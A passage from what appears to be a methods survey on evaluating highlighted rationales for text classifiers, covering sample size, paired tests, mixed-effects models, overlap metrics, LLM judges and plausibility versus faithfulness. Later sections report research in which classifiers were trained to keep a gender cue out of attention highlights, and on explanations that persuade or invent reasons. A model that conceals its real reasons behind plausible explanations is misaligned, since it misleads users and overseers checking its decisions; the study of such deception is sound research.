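Agreement also depends on whether the items differ in the quality being rated. When raters judged summaries, ranking gave a higher alpha than scoring for coherence (0.43 against 0.22) but a lower one for repetition (0.18 against 0.27). Most summaries had no repetition, so raters who had to rank them without ties were probably making arbitrary choices. In a rationale study, random words should produce more disagreement than good rationales, so a single agreement figure for all methods is hard to interpret.

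### Is .92 better than .88?

In the study of FRESH, workers labelled 92 of 100 film reviews correctly with FRESH's spans and 88 with those of Lei and colleagues' model. If the two scores came from separate samples of 100 reviews, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 100 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 100) = 0.042

and the 95% confidence interval would be 0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.042, or about −.04 to .12. The data are therefore compatible with a clear lead for FRESH and with a small lead for its competitor.

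A larger sample would narrow the interval. Power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a population in which 65% of people prefer system B. More than 80% of samples of 100 people will show a significant preference, but only about 30% of samples of 25 will.

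For two separate samples, the number of texts needed per method is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 belongs to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. With .92 and .88, n is about 880. The whole Movies dataset has only 1,999 reviews, including those used for training.

With 100 texts per method, the power to detect a true difference of .04 is about 16%. An observed difference would have to be at least about .08, twice the true one, to be significant. Card and colleagues warn that small studies exaggerate differences in this way, because only those inflated by chance reach significance. The median human evaluation of generated text also covers 100 items, according to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022).

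#### Using the pairs

Both methods explained the same 100 reviews, so treating the two samples as separate discards information. Comparing the methods review by review removes from the calculation the reviews that are easy with any rationale or too hard with any rationale, which don't help show which method is better.

McNemar's test does this for yes/no outcomes. It uses only the texts on which one method succeeded and the other failed. If b is the number of texts on which only the first method succeeded and c the number on which only the second did, then

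χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When b + c is small, an exact version of the test is safer. It gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each of the b + c texts were a fair coin toss.

Jain and colleagues published only the totals, which show that b − c is 4 but don't determine b + c. The table shows three possible values of b + c and, for each, the number of shared texts that would give 80% power if the same proportions held in a larger study.

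| Both right | Only FRESH right | Only Lei and colleagues right | Both wrong | Exact p-value | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 11 | 7 | 1 | .48 | 880 |
| 85 | 7 | 3 | 5 | .34 | 490 |
| 88 | 4 | 0 | 8 | .13 | 190 |

Pairing barely reduces the sample needed when the methods fail on different reviews, as in the first row, but can reduce it by more than three quarters when they mostly fail on the same ones. In the last row, the exact p-value is 1/8, the probability that four coin tosses all land the same way, even though χ² is exactly 4, which looks significant. No other table with these totals has a smaller exact p-value, so the difference between .92 and .88 is not significant by the exact test, however the outcomes were paired. Publishing the result for every text would let readers do the paired analysis themselves.

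### Variation that averages conceal

Each of those 100 outcomes was a majority vote among three workers. Suppose that with method A all three workers are right on 90 texts and all three are wrong on the other 10. With method B, two workers are right on 90 texts and one is right on the other 10. Both methods score .90 by majority vote, but a single reader would be right 90% of the time with A and 63% of the time with B.

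Analysing every answer separately avoids this loss but can produce false results if the analysis treats the answers as independent. Suppose three people judge two methods on 100 texts, and two of them dislike scattered words. They express that dislike on every text, so a t-test counts it 200 times, although it comes from two people. Steen and Markert measured how often this leads to a false result by generating artificial ratings for systems that were equally good on average. Standard tests produced up to eight times as many false positives as they should have, and the problem was worse with few raters.

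Averaging can also hide how much the results depend on the texts. With 300 judgments per method, researchers could have three people judge each of 100 texts or one person judge each of 300. If texts differ from each other as much as judgments of the same text do, the second plan halves the variance of a method's average score. Steen and Markert likewise found that, for the same money, one judgment per summary gave more reliable comparisons of systems than several. But researchers can't measure agreement unless more than one person judges at least some of the texts.

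#### A mixed-effects model

A mixed-effects model analyses every answer while keeping track of which text and which rater it came from. For answers that are right or wrong, it can take this form:

logit P(correct) = α + βₘ + uₜ + vᵣ + sₜₘ + wᵣₘ

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, going from 88% to 92% is a step of 0.45, the same as going from 50% to 61%. The terms are:

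- α, the level for a reference method, such as random words
- βₘ, how much better or worse method m is than the reference
- uₜ, how easy text t is
- vᵣ, how often rater r is right in general
- sₜₘ, how much better or worse method m does on text t than its average would suggest
- wᵣₘ, how much better or worse method m does with rater r than its average would suggest

The study's aim is to estimate the β terms. The model treats the other four sets of terms as random draws from zero-mean normal distributions and estimates each set's variance. If raters differ greatly in which method suits them, wᵣₘ varies widely and the confidence intervals for the β terms become wider, as they should when only a few people took part. A model without sₜₘ and wᵣₘ would allow for strict raters and hard texts but assume that each method's effect is the same for every rater and text.

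Ratings from 1 to 5 need an ordinal version because the steps may not be equal. Moving a rater from 4 to 5 may take a much better rationale than moving one from 3 to 4. The ordinal model therefore estimates thresholds between the ratings, as in the analysis of the heatmap experiments. With μ꜀ as the threshold just above rating c, it is:

logit P(rating ≤ c) = μ꜀ − (βₘ + uₜ + vᵣ + sₜₘ + wᵣₘ)

Steen and Markert used a model of this kind. Most researchers average ratings as if the steps between them were equal. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a count in which 68 of 85 papers did this, and a study which found that doing so makes real differences harder to detect. Schuff rules out the t-test for yes/no answers.

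### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing k methods gives k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the seven kinds of rationale in the FRESH study make 21 pairs. If all seven were equally good and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 66% chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level (1 − 0.95²¹). The comparisons share data, so the real chance is somewhat lower, but still far above 5%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, here 0.05 / 21 = 0.0024. The Šidák correction, which Xu and Malkin used, gives almost the same threshold. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. With p-values of 0.012, 0.03 and 0.20, the first passes because it is below 0.0167, but the second fails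 because it is above 0.025. Steen and Markert used Tukey's adjustment, which is designed for comparing every pair.

Asking participants more questions also increases the number of comparisons. A study that measures accuracy, confidence and readability has three chances to find that one method in a pair is better. Choosing one main outcome in advance prevents researchers from treating whichever measure favours their method as the main result.

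### A worked design for three methods

Suppose researchers want to know which of attention, integrated gradients and LIME selects the words that best convey a BERT classifier's decision on film reviews. Readers see only the rationale and choose "positive", "negative" or "can't tell". The main outcome is the share of answers that match the classifier's label, with "can't tell" counted as a failure.

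In all five conditions, every rationale is one unbroken span of 20 words, shown in the same typeface and with its original punctuation. The three methods each use the span with the highest total score. The random condition uses a span that starts at a random point. For the gold condition, an annotator reads the review, learns which label the classifier gave, and marks the 20-word span that best supports that label.

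**Sample size.** The researchers want 80% power to detect a difference between .80 and .85. There are three pairs of methods, so they plan for a significance level of 0.05/3, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.39. They need about 1,200 answers per condition, or 6,000 in total.

The sample contains 600 reviews, 450 that the classifier labelled correctly and 150 that it labelled incorrectly, with equal numbers of positive and negative predictions in each group. If the classifier is 95% accurate, finding 150 errors takes about 3,000 reviews.

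The reviews form 15 blocks of 40. Each block has five lists, which rotate the conditions as in a Latin square, and two people read each list, so the study needs 150 readers. Each reader sees 40 different reviews in random order, eight in each condition. Six of those eight have a correct prediction and two have an incorrect one. Because two people judge every version of every review, the researchers can measure agreement and make a rough estimate of sₜₘ.

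**Recruitment.** Readers must be fluent in English. The instructions ask them not to use AI and include a comprehension question. The session ends with an open question, and the researchers record readers' typing as they answer it. The researchers replace anyone who meets the exclusion rules, without looking at that person's answers. A session lasts about 18 minutes, at 20 seconds per item plus a few minutes for the rest, and costs $4.50 at $15 an hour. The 150 sessions cost $675 before fees and replacements. The gold spans add about 30 hours of reading, at three minutes per review.

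The formula for the sample size ignores differences between readers and texts, so the researchers run a small pilot to estimate them. They then follow the simulation procedure that Card and colleagues recommend. They generate thousands of artificial datasets in which one method's true score is .85 and the other's is .80, analyse each dataset as planned, and count how often the difference is significant and favours the better method. If that happens less than 80% of the time, they add readers and reviews.

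They fit the mixed-effects model for right and wrong answers and apply Holm's correction to the three pairwise comparisons of methods. The secondary outcomes are the results for the classifier's errors and the comparisons with the random and gold spans.

Suppose the shares are .62 for random spans, .70 for LIME, .78 for attention, .80 for integrated gradients and .90 for gold spans. A simple calculation that treats the answers as independent puts LIME clearly behind the other two methods. It gives an interval of about −.01 to .05 for the difference between attention and integrated gradients, and the mixed-effects model would probably give a wider one. The researchers could report that both methods beat LIME with these reviews and spans, and that integrated gradients closed about two thirds of the gap between random and gold spans, but they could not say whether integrated gradients or attention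 did better.

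## Gold rationales and LLM judges as substitutes for new human judgments

A human study covers only the methods it includes. To compare a later method with them, researchers have to recruit new readers and show them the old rationales as well as the new ones, because scores from different groups of people aren't strictly comparable. Researchers also try many variants of a method before they publish one, and few can pay for a study of each.

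Researchers use two substitutes for new human judgments. One is overlap with gold rationales, which people mark once and a program can then compare with any number of machine rationales. The other is an LLM judge, a large language model given the instructions a human rater would get. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, obtained almost nine million usable ratings from 14 language models, compared with about 10,400 from 216 human participants.

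### Token F1 and intersection over union

With H for the words a person marked and M for those a method selected, ERASER's token F1 and intersection over union (IoU) are

F1 = 2 × |H ∩ M| / (|H| + |M|)

IoU = |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|

In *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*, Sen, Samory and colleagues give the example "He's not too bad", which an annotator calls positive because of the words "not", "too" and "bad". In a table, they score four possible machine rationales against those three words.

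| Machine rationale | Shared words | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| not … bad | 2 | .80 | .67 |
| too bad | 2 | .80 | .67 |
| bad | 1 | .50 | .33 |
| He's not too bad | 3 | .86 | .75 |

"Too bad" scores as high as "not … bad", although it drops the negation and reads as a complaint. Both measures count every word equally, so omitting a word that reverses the meaning lowers the score no more than omitting any other. The whole sentence scores highest, even though it leaves nothing out.

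For a single text, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures rank rationales the same way. Across a set of texts, they can rank methods differently because researchers usually convert IoU to a yes/no match with a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to an F1 of two thirds. Suppose method A has an F1 of .70 on every text, and method B has 1.00 on half the texts and .60 on the rest. B has the higher average F1 (.80 against .70), but it matches on only half the texts, while A matches on all of them.

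Such reversals occur in practice. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained versions of BERT to detect hate speech and to direct their attention to the words annotators had marked. Besides IoU and F1, they computed AUPRC, which measures how well a model's scores rank the marked words above the others without depending on a single cut-off. One training procedure, MRP, teaches the model to reconstruct hidden parts of the human rationales before it learns the labels. The MRP version that used words most annotators had marked had a much higher AUPRC than the version that used words any annotator had marked (.745 against .239), but a much lower IoU (.141 against .495).

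Across about ten model variants on the English data, IoU had a correlation of .78 with token F1 but .01 with AUPRC. Part of the gap may arise because AUPRC used the average of the annotators' marks as its reference, while the other two used the majority's. Papers that report different overlap measures may therefore rank the same methods differently even if none of them contains an error.

F1 also rises with the share of the text that people mark. If an annotator marks 20% of the words and a method picks 20% at random, about a fifth of its picks will be right, so F1 will be about .20. If both shares are 45%, F1 will be about .45. Brandl and Eberle therefore chose Cohen's kappa, which stays near zero in both cases.

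### What the annotators were asked to mark

The length and content of a gold rationale depend on the instructions annotators receive. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, had Mechanical Turk workers annotate the same 100 film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset under seven different instructions. Three workers annotated each sentence under each instruction. Four instructions were vague and asked for the "words" or the "parts" that either "support" the sentiment or are "critical for predicting" it. Two added four example annotations, which marked either a few key words or whole phrases. The seventh gave a concrete test, asking workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident of the sentiment.

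Chiang and Lee then compared these annotations with saliency scores from five sources for one BERT classifier. Smooth gradient averages the gradients over several slightly altered copies of the input, and occlusion measures how much the output changes when one word is masked. Each method selected about as many words as the three workers had marked on average. The agreement scores are Cohen's kappa between each method and whichever of the three workers matched it best.

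| Instruction | Share of words marked | Gradient | Smooth gradient | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 21% | .42 | .42 | .47 | .34 | .33 |
| Words critical for predicting | 29% | .42 | .43 | .40 | .32 | .32 |
| Parts that support | 32% | .39 | .40 | .42 | .34 | .32 |
| Words that support | 36% | .42 | .41 | .39 | .32 | .30 |
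| Parts that support, key-word examples | 36% | .42 | .40 | .37 | .30 | .29 |
| Parts critical for predicting | 38% | .42 | .42 | .35 | .28 | .31 |
| Parts that support, whole-phrase examples | 45% | .41 | .41 | .34 | .26 | .27 |

Integrated gradients came first under two instructions and third under the other five. Their scores ranged from .34 to .47, while those for plain gradients stayed between .39 and .42. A researcher could therefore support the claim that integrated gradients are the most plausible method by asking workers about removal, or refute it by showing them examples of whole phrases.

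Annotation length seems to explain most of this. The more words people marked, the worse integrated gradients did, with one small exception. Occlusion and LIME also did worse, but by less. Each method had to select more words when the annotations were longer, so the first few words from integrated gradients probably matched people's choices better than the later ones. But Chiang and Lee did not vary length separately from wording, and they give no confidence intervals for these 100 sentences.

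The three gradient methods ranked ahead of occlusion and LIME under every instruction. Scoring each method against its best-matching annotator inflates all the figures, because a method needs to agree with only one of the three annotators.

Chiang and Lee repeated the experiment with 100 commonsense questions from the CoS-E dataset, and the instruction hardly affected the scores. Across all seven instructions, plain and smooth gradients scored .55 to .61, integrated gradients .29 to .36, occlusion .29 to .32 and LIME .18 to .25. Integrated gradients, which ranked first on film reviews under some instructions, scored little more than half as much as plain gradients here. Changing the dataset altered the ranking more than changing the instruction did.

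The CoS-E scores also show that overlap with gold rationales depends little on what a classifier does. This BERT model answered only 48.5% of the development questions correctly, but the saliency scores were always computed for the correct answer, even when the model ranked another answer higher. High overlap here means that gradients for the correct answer fall on the words people would mark, which does not explain the model's decisions.

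Careless annotators also introduce errors. Workers had to mark at least one word, but on CoS-E about 17% of the annotations from workers with approval rates above 80% were empty, compared with about 1.7% from workers with rates above 95%. Chiang and Lee still found obviously bad work at every level, such as annotations that marked only the first word, including some from workers with the platform's "Master" qualification, so they selected workers by hand for the main experiment.

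Users of published gold rationales often can't check for such problems. Chiang and Lee looked up how annotators had produced the rationales for the seven datasets in ERASER. They found the annotators' qualifications but not the detailed instructions for three datasets, and the reverse for the other four.

### Human rationales under the tests for machine rationales

Using human rationales as the reference answer assumes that they are good. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) checked this by applying the word-deletion tests to human rationales on various datasets and models, and found that the rationales did not necessarily do well.

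That isn't surprising for comprehensiveness. In the film review, an annotator who marks only "superb" has given a good reason for the label "positive". But the classifier can still use "moved me to tears" after "superb" is removed, so its output hardly changes and the rationale fails the test. Sen and colleagues point out that some annotation projects ask for every word that justifies a label, while others ask only for enough words to justify it. Rationales of the second kind were not meant to pass this test.

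Carton and colleagues also found that the tests needed correcting for the model's baseline behaviour. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of .95 for the full review, .90 for the rationale alone and .85 for an empty text. The rationale looks almost perfectly sufficient because it loses only .05, but that is half of the .10 that the full review adds over the empty text. Their normalized version of sufficiency therefore gives the rationale a score of .5.

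Results from newer models raise the same doubt about human rationales as a standard of faithfulness. Brandl and Eberle gradually masked the words their language models had quoted as evidence and measured each model's preference for the correct answer. Over the first tenth of the text, masking the quoted words weakened the preference at least as much as masking the words people had marked. A model's own evidence can therefore matter more to its answer than the gold rationale does, and in such cases evidence that matched the gold rationale perfectly would be less faithful.

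Brandl and Eberle also report that the quoted words did better in this test than the words with the highest LRP or gradient×input scores. The comparison favours the quotations because the researchers masked quoted and human-marked words in whichever order weakened the answer fastest, but masked the attribution methods' words in order of their scores. When they masked the quoted words in random order, the effect was less pronounced.

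The overlap between the evidence models quoted and human rationales depended heavily on the task. When four language models looked for signs of excessive overtime in news articles about forced labour, their agreement with the human rationales (kappa) ranged from .21 to .48. Words such as "hours" make overtime easy to identify. Abuse of workers' vulnerability has no such keywords, and agreement was only .12 to .17. The same method would therefore look far more plausible if it were tested on overtime than on vulnerability.

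In the forced-labour articles, function words such as "the" and "of" made up 12% to 25% of the words with the highest attribution scores, compared with 34% to 39% of human rationales and 35% to 38% of quoted evidence. High scores tended to go to names, dates and traces of the publisher, such as "Reuters" and "CNN". Quoted evidence thus reads more like a human rationale than the top-scoring words do, but Brandl and Eberle did not ask people whether they found it more convincing.

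### Ratings and overlap for the same rationales

A direct check on overlap needs human ratings of rationales that also have overlap scores. Muscato and colleagues attempted such a check. Five human annotators, who differed in age, gender and nationality, rated the plausibility of highlights on 40 English posts from 1 to 5. The instructions asked whether the highlights made sense and whether the annotator would have picked similar words. The posts came from four groups, one for each combination of correct or wrong label and correct or wrong rationale.

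This design could have shown whether people gave lower ratings to rationales that differed from the gold ones, and whether a wrong label changed that. But Muscato and colleagues don't report whether the ratings correlate with the overlap scores. They describe the judgments as highly subjective and discuss two posts. On the first, four of the five annotators gave the highlights a 4 and the fifth gave a 3. On the second, two gave a 4 and the others gave a 3, a 2 and a 1. All the highlights came from one model, so even a full analysis could not have shown whether overlap scores rank methods as people do.

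Disagreement between annotators also limits what a gold rationale can represent. When two annotators marked the same English post, their selections had an average IoU of .35, well below the usual threshold for a match. On Portuguese posts, which two experts had annotated, the average was .67. A gold rationale made from the words the majority selected hides this disagreement, and a method that exactly reproduces one annotator's selection may score badly against it.

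Separate studies only partly agree on how explanation methods rank. On film reviews, Chiang and Lee found gradients ahead of LIME, and the crowdsourcing experiment by Lu and colleagues, who also explained BERT classifiers, found broadly the same order. In Nguyen's forward-prediction study, however, people guessed the network's output about equally well with gradients, LIME and word omission (a form of occlusion). In the ratings that Böck and colleagues collected for counter speech, LIME beat integrated gradients. Different texts and classifiers may account for some of this disagreement.

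Overlap with gold rationales is most likely to rank methods as people do when the classifier is right, the differences between methods are large, and annotators and raters answered similar questions. It can fail badly when the classifier is wrong, as when A2R+P, a method compared with UNIREX, matched the gold rationales for labels it hadn't predicted. Sen and colleagues add that overlap is the wrong measure for a system meant to find patterns people have missed. Chiang and Lee collected no ratings of the machine rationales, so it remains untested which of their seven instructions would bring the overlap ranking closest to people's preferences.

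### LLM judges

Unlike overlap metrics, an LLM judge needs no gold rationale and can assess explanations of wrong predictions. But it can substitute for human raters only if its ratings resemble theirs. The two studies below concern free-text explanations, which are fluent prose, so their results may not carry over to highlighted words.

Wardatzky and colleagues used a system that recommends films by following links, for instance from a film the user has watched to its genre and then to another film. A language model turned each recommendation into an explanation, with different information in its prompt in each of 18 conditions. People rated 20 explanations from each of five conditions by scoring six statements, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation", from 1 to 5. The 14 LLM judges received the same statements. The table shows the averages over all six statements.

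| Information in the prompt | People: average | Rank | LLM judges: average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay reader, goal of transparency | 3.629 | 1 | 3.548 | 2 |
| Lay reader, viewing history, goal of transparency | 3.573 | 2 | 3.539 | 3 |
| Lay reader, viewing history | 3.495 | 3 | 3.474 | 4 |
| Viewing history | 3.494 | 4 | 3.584 | 1 |
| Only the link the system had followed | 3.118 | 5 | 2.608 | 5 |

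People and LLM judges agreed on the worst condition, which was clearly behind the others. They agreed on the order of only three of the six pairs among the remaining four conditions, which is the number expected by chance. People's average scores for these four differ by less than 0.14 points, so another sample of people might also have ordered them differently.

The explanations people liked best came from a prompt that contained neither the user's history nor the link, so the model had to invent the reasons. People and the LLM judges preferred these explanations to the ones based on the true link, which is worrying for both kinds of judge. Replacing people with a language model would not have revealed that the reasons were invented.

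Of the LLM judges, Grok 4.1 Fast agreed most closely with people, with a rank correlation of .41 and a Krippendorff's alpha of .45, and larger models generally did better than small ones. The judges did worst on the statement that an explanation would help users notice wrong recommendations. People who rated an explanation highly on the other statements tended to rate it highly on this one too, whereas the LLM judges treated this statement as separate from the rest.

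LLM judges also varied less than people. For the link-only explanations on which the models agreed most, the standard deviation of the ratings was 0.55 among models and 1.26 among people. For those on which the models agreed least, it was 0.80 among models and 1.28 among people. The average rank correlation was .66 between two models and .08 to .24, depending on the condition, between two people.

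This narrow spread makes an LLM study look more precise than it is. Fourteen similar models are not equivalent to 14 people with different tastes, and adding a fifteenth would shrink the confidence interval without bringing the average closer to human opinion. Repeated runs of one model wouldn't help either, since they only measure that model's consistency. Because the models agree so closely, their ratings don't show how many readers would dislike a rationale.

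People and LLM judges both tended to rate longer explanations higher, with a correlation between word count and rating of .458 for people and .506 for LLM judges. People rated only 100 explanations, so this gap is too small to show that length is more closely tied to the LLM judges' ratings. Explanations that were harder to read also tended to get higher ratings, and this link did seem stronger for the LLM judges. The correlation between rating and a standard reading-ease score was −.533 for them and −.307 for people.

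Neither correlation proves that length itself raised the ratings. The link-only explanations were the shortest, at about 28 words, and also the least informative, which could explain much of the correlation. With extracted rationales, researchers can avoid this problem by having every method select the same number of words. If lengths differ, human ratings may be affected too, since participants in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's study tended to prefer the model with more highlighted text.

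#### Errors that shrink or reverse a difference

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, show that an LLM judge's agreement with people can depend heavily on the question. Their models wrote reasons why an image was or wasn't persuasive, and GPT-5, acting as the judge, answered two yes/no questions about those reasons. The first was whether the model's decision about the image followed from its reasons. GPT-5 reached 99.6% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the "yes" cases and on the "no" cases) against the majority of three people, who rarely disagreed with each other. The second was whether the image supported the reasons, and there GPT-5 had a kappa of only .145 with the majority.

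Lee and colleagues then studied the errors, rewrote the guidelines, added five examples and replaced GPT-5 with GPT-6 Astra. Kappa rose to .418 and balanced accuracy to 80.1%. Because they changed the prompt and the model together, the gain can't be attributed to either change alone. The three human judges were also members of the research team, and outside raters might have applied a different standard. On 300 further cases, the LLM judge rejected reasons that people accepted in most of the disagreements.

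Such a judge can still rank methods correctly if it makes the same errors with all of them. Let a be the share of acceptable rationales that it accepts and b the share of unacceptable ones that it accepts by mistake. A method with a true share p of acceptable rationales then scores

a × p + b × (1 − p)

so a difference between two methods shrinks by the factor a − b. With a balanced accuracy of 80%, that factor is .60, and a true lead of 10 points appears as 6.

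Suppose 80% of method A's rationales and 70% of method B's are acceptable, and the judge accepts 75% of good rationales (a = .75) and 15% of bad ones (b = .15). A then scores .63 and B .57. But if A produces scattered words, and the judge accepts only 65% of its good rationales because they read badly, A drops to .55, below B. Overall agreement with people can't reveal this bias, so researchers have to compare the judge with people separately for each method.

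Neither study tested extraction methods in this way. The best LLM judge of rationales extracted from court cases agreed with a single lawyer at a kappa of .40, on a sample too small to rank methods. If a judge is given the marked words as plain text, its input leaves out colours and the width of highlighted boxes, so its ratings may not reflect display effects that influence people.

LLM judges are therefore better suited to discarding poor explanations than to choosing the best one. Wardatzky and colleagues suggest using them to select explanations for a human study. In their data, dropping the link-only condition would have been safe, but keeping only the judges' favourite would have eliminated the three conditions that people rated highest.

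## What a plausible rationale says about the model

Raters can't see how the classifier made its decision, so they tend to compare the highlighted words with the reasons they would have given. If the classifier relied on other words, an extraction method can score well by leaving those words out.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, imagine a classifier that wrongly labels this review negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The classifier has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. Suppose it adds up one weight per word and labels the text negative if the sum is below zero. "Interesting" has a weight of 1.0, "disappointed" −0.5, "Iran" −2.0, and every other word zero.

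| Text the classifier reads | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | −1.5 | negative |
| "Hawaii" in place of "Iran" | 0.5 | positive |
| "disappointed" removed | −1.0 | negative |
| "Iran" alone | −2.0 | negative |
| "disappointed" alone | −0.5 | negative |

Method A highlights "Iran" and method B highlights "disappointed". A's rationale is more faithful, because replacing "Iran" changes the label and removing "disappointed" does not. But B would score higher on most of the tests that researchers use. Raters would probably say that "disappointed" supports the label better, and an annotator asked to justify "negative" would mark it. B would even do better at ordinary forward prediction, since "disappointed" suggests the classifier's answer and "Iran" doesn't. A would do better if people had to predict the label for the version with "Hawaii", as in the counterfactual test by Hase and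 Bansal.

If the classifier had relied on "disappointed", B's rationale would have been both faithful and plausible. Plausibility therefore indicates faithfulness only when the classifier's reasons resemble people's, and users often want to find out whether they do.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, demonstrated the problem with a handwritten-digit classifier simple enough to calculate each pixel's contribution exactly. At first, the pixel that contributed most was always inside a box drawn around the digit, so the plausibility score was 100%. They then changed the weights so that the top left corner contributed most. This added the same amount to every digit's total, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the plausibility score fell to zero.

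Wang and Wang criticise the measure for penalising a faithful explanation. However, the corner pixel raises the totals for 7 and 1 equally, so it is no reason to choose 7 over 1. An explanation that ranks it first is arguably poor. "Iran" is a better example because it changes the label.

They also argue that implausible explanations are the "really useful" ones, because they may expose a model's odd behaviour. "Iran" would expose such behaviour, as did the message-header words that LIME found in the newsgroup classifier. But random words look implausible too. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) note in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* that an implausible explanation can come from a fault in the model or in the extraction method, and people can't tell which from the explanation alone. An implausible rationale is therefore a reason to test the model, for instance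 by replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii".

### Highlights that concealed a bias

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to leave an important cue out of their highlights. The task was to decide from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which made gender a useful clue. An LSTM was right 96.4% of the time with words such as "she" and "Mr." in the text, and 93.3% without them.

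They then trained the LSTM with an added penalty for attention to gender words:

penalty = −λ × log(1 − share of attention on gender words)

With λ at 0.1, the share of attention on gender words fell from 50.3% to 0.08%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. The LSTM could still use gender because it passes information from each word to neighbouring words before attention weighs them.

Three graduate students looked at 50 predictions from each of three versions of the classifier, with words highlighted according to attention. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and none with the penalty. They also rated how well the highlights captured the factors behind the predictions, from 1 to 4, and gave ordinary attention 3.00 and the version with the penalty 2.67. A third version, trained with a different technique, put most of its attention on a single uninformative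 word. The students saw no influence of gender there either, but rated its highlights only 1.00. Leaving out gender words was enough to hide the bias, but the students believed the highlights only when they included sensible words such as "medicine".

With only three participants, the ratings are a rough indication. The instructions also said that the highlighted words were thought to be responsible for the prediction, so people had little reason to suspect gender when no gender word was highlighted. The highlights that exposed the bias scored slightly higher than those that concealed it. The study shows that plausible highlights can mislead people, but not that they score higher than more revealing ones.

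### Persuasion as a goal

Jacovi and Goldberg make the stronger claim that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue. They observe that people explain things for different purposes, such as teaching, assigning blame or justifying a decision. Justification serves the person who gives the explanation. Someone who asks why an AI system made a decision wants to understand the process, not to be persuaded that the decision was right. Designing a system to give plausible explanations therefore serves a goal that its users don't share. Jacovi and Goldberg compare a persuasive explanation of a wrong decision to a lie rather than an innocent mistake.

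The comparison with lying is the weakest part of the argument, because a classifier has no intentions. But developers do, and if they reward convincing explanations of wrong predictions, they make errors harder to notice. The argument also concerns plausibility as a goal, and researchers who only measure plausibility aren't trying to persuade anyone. That distinction matters less once developers choose methods by their plausibility scores. Choosing method B because raters preferred it hides "Iran" from users just as effectively as training a method to hide it.

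People can be persuaded even about everyday matters they understand well. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for and against 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers to commonsense questions. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument against the correct answer, "bedroom", was that many people share one. For each answer and type of argument, five participants on Prolific rated the answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

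| Questions and answers | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations, correct | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social situations, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General knowledge, correct | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General knowledge, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers but lowered those of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that correct answers were rated lower because calling an obvious answer "plausible" makes it sound less certain. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters may have contributed to these changes. Comparing the ratings given with arguments for and against an answer avoids this problem, and those ratings differed by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

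These were written arguments about answers, not highlights that explain a classifier's decision, so the effect may differ in size for highlights. But the result complicates the idea that raters compare a rationale with their own reasons, because reading an argument can change those reasons.

### Changing the model's reasons

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, reply that one can pursue plausibility without training the explanation to persuade. They leave the extraction method alone and train the classifier to rely on better reasons. Training minimises a weighted sum:

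w₁ × classification loss + w₂ × rationale loss, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

The rationale loss falls when a human rationale alone points to the correct label more strongly than random words from the same text do. The researchers tried many weightings to see how much accuracy they lost for each gain in plausibility. They measured plausibility by AUPRC, comparing LIME's scores with the words annotators had marked. The table gives the changes for the versions they selected, with accuracy and AUPRC in percentage points. DistilBERT and BERT-Mini are small versions of BERT, and the third classifier uses only word frequencies.

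| Texts and classifier | Accuracy | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | −0.03 |
| Hate speech, BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | −0.05 |
| Hate speech, word frequencies | −9.35 | +6.96 | −0.10 |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 | −0.05 |
| Film reviews, BERT-Mini | +0.28 | +0.39 | −0.02 |
| Film reviews, word frequencies | +0.56 | +0.85 | +0.01 |

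The largest gain in plausibility came with a drop of more than nine points in accuracy. The other gains were small and came with little loss of accuracy, and they may be somewhat inflated because the researchers picked these versions by hand from plots of the test results.

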